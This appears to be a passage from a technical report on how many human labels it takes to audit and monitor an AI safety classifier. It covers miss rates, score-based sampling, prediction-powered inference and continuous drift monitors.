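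Suppose the deployer labels 385 flagged and 750 unflagged texts and finds that 40% of the flagged ones and 2% of the unflagged ones are harmful. If the classifier flags 20% of all texts, then 8% of all texts are harmful and flagged, and 1.6% are harmful but not flagged. Prevalence is therefore 9.6%, the false-positive rate is 13.3% and the miss rate is 17%.

The audit measures the false-positive rate much better than the miss rate. The false-positive rate is probably between 12% and 14%, so it has clearly risen from 5%. But the harmful share of unflagged texts could be between 1% and 3%, which puts the miss rate between about 9% and 23%. The deployer therefore can't tell whether the miss rate has changed from 20%. If the deployer is only concerned with precision, 97 labels would be enough to notice a fall from 64% to 40%.

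Measuring the miss rate takes a very large number of labels when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, but only about 0.2% of the unflagged answers are. Estimating that share to within 0.1 percentage points requires labeling about 8,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers.

Han and colleagues, who proved that unlabelled data can't determine the error rate for each class, also worked out how many labels an audit needs. In general, halving the allowed error in a threshold takes four times as many labels, and no method of using the labels avoids this. Their method needs at least 42 labelled harmful texts to set a threshold that catches at least 90% of harmful texts, with 95% confidence that the guarantee holds for both classes. With fewer, the only threshold it can guarantee is one that flags everything. If harmful text makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample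 needs about 4,200 texts to include 42 harmful ones.

Proving that a guard meets a fixed standard can take more labels than estimating its error rate. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Available Guardrails* how many labels it takes to certify that at most 10% of a classifier's accepted decisions are wrong. For a guard, the accepted decisions would be the texts it blocks automatically. If the true error rate is 5%, 179 labelled decisions give an 80% chance of passing the test at 95% confidence. At that error rate, certifying 50 categories of harm separately takes 450 labels per category. If the true error rate is 9%, it takes 13,407 per category, because it is hard to prove that a rate so close to the limit is below it.

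### Choosing texts by score

The guard's scores can make an audit more efficient. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 unflagged texts score just below the threshold and 14% of them are harmful, while only 0.3% of the other 7,000 are. Overall, 2% of the unflagged texts are harmful. With 375 labels from each group, the estimate is:

(1,000 ÷ 8,000) × 14% + (7,000 ÷ 8,000) × 0.3% = 2.0%

With the same total of 750 labels, the margin of error falls from 1 point to about 0.65. A simple random sample would need about 1,760 labels to do as well. The deployer must weight each group by its size, because the harmful share of the labelled texts alone is 7%.

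Misleading scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the deployer knows each text's chance of selection and every text has some chance. Never sampling the lowest-scoring texts would hide the confident misses that the deployer most needs to find.

Yue and Vance used a more elaborate version of this method to study how toxicity varies within discussions. Its intervals were 0.75 times as wide as those of a method that used the same predictions but chose texts uniformly. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the uniform method would need about 1.8 times as many labels to match it. The gain could differ for a guard's error rates, because Yue and Vance favoured comments that mattered most for the trends they were measuring.

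### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

A deployer can also combine a few human labels with many labels from a second model, the checker of the previous section. This method, called prediction-powered inference, uses the human labels to measure the checker's bias and then subtracts it:

error rate = rate according to the checker on unlabelled texts + (rate according to people − rate according to the checker on the labelled texts)

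Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 machine texts. The guard is wrong on 10% of the other 9,500 according to the checker. Among the 500, the checker finds 52 mistakes (10.4%) and people find 70 (14%). The checker's error rate for the guard is therefore 3.6 points too low on the labeled texts, and adding that difference to 10% gives a corrected estimate of 13.6%.

The correction is unbiased no matter how poor the checker is, because people label a random sample of the same traffic. A better checker makes the estimate more precise. If the checker and the people disagree about the guard's decision on 30 of the 500 texts, the margin of error is 2.2 points, compared with 3.0 using the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the checker would take about 450 more human labels.

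*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a continuous monitor. At each step, the monitor receives one human label and 15 unlabelled items, and updates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift and any checker. The monitor also weights the checker's labels by how useful they have been so far.

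One test of the monitor used a language model that answered questions, with harder questions added from step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, or at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the checker. A monitor that used only the human labels raised an alarm at about step 530. In an image test, a monitor that used no human labels never raised an alarm.

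The savings were therefore modest, and even the best version took about 170 steps to confirm a change that had already passed the limit. The delay arises partly because constant checking requires wider intervals, and partly because the monitor averages over its whole history, so a long period of good performance dilutes a recent deterioration. The standard settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would mean a longer wait. A deployer worried about misses could track the share of texts that are harmful and unflagged, instead of all errors.

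### Small changes in the error rate

Priye and colleagues measured how well monitoring detects concept shift, which does not show up in unlabelled data. Their classifiers sorted users' requests to a digital assistant by intent, and acted only when they seemed reliable enough. To simulate concept shift, the researchers turned some confident, correct decisions into errors without changing the requests.

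Their monitor watched two signals at 40 checkpoints and labelled 5% of the traffic. When the change affected 2.5% of decisions, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe was one request, it had only about 100 labels. With 100 labels, an error rate estimated at 5% has a standard error of 2.2 points, almost as large as the change.

When a change affected 5% of the decisions, recalibrating on new labels brought precision back to 91%, but the classifiers then acted on only about half of the requests. At 10%, recalibration could no longer certify any threshold, so the classifiers stopped acting. A change in class proportions was easier to handle. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 75%. Reweighting with the known proportions raised it to 94%, although the classifiers then acted on only 46% of requests.

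Small changes in the error rate are detectable with enough labels. A deployer needs labels for about 540 randomly chosen texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% in a single test, and more if the test is repeated every week.
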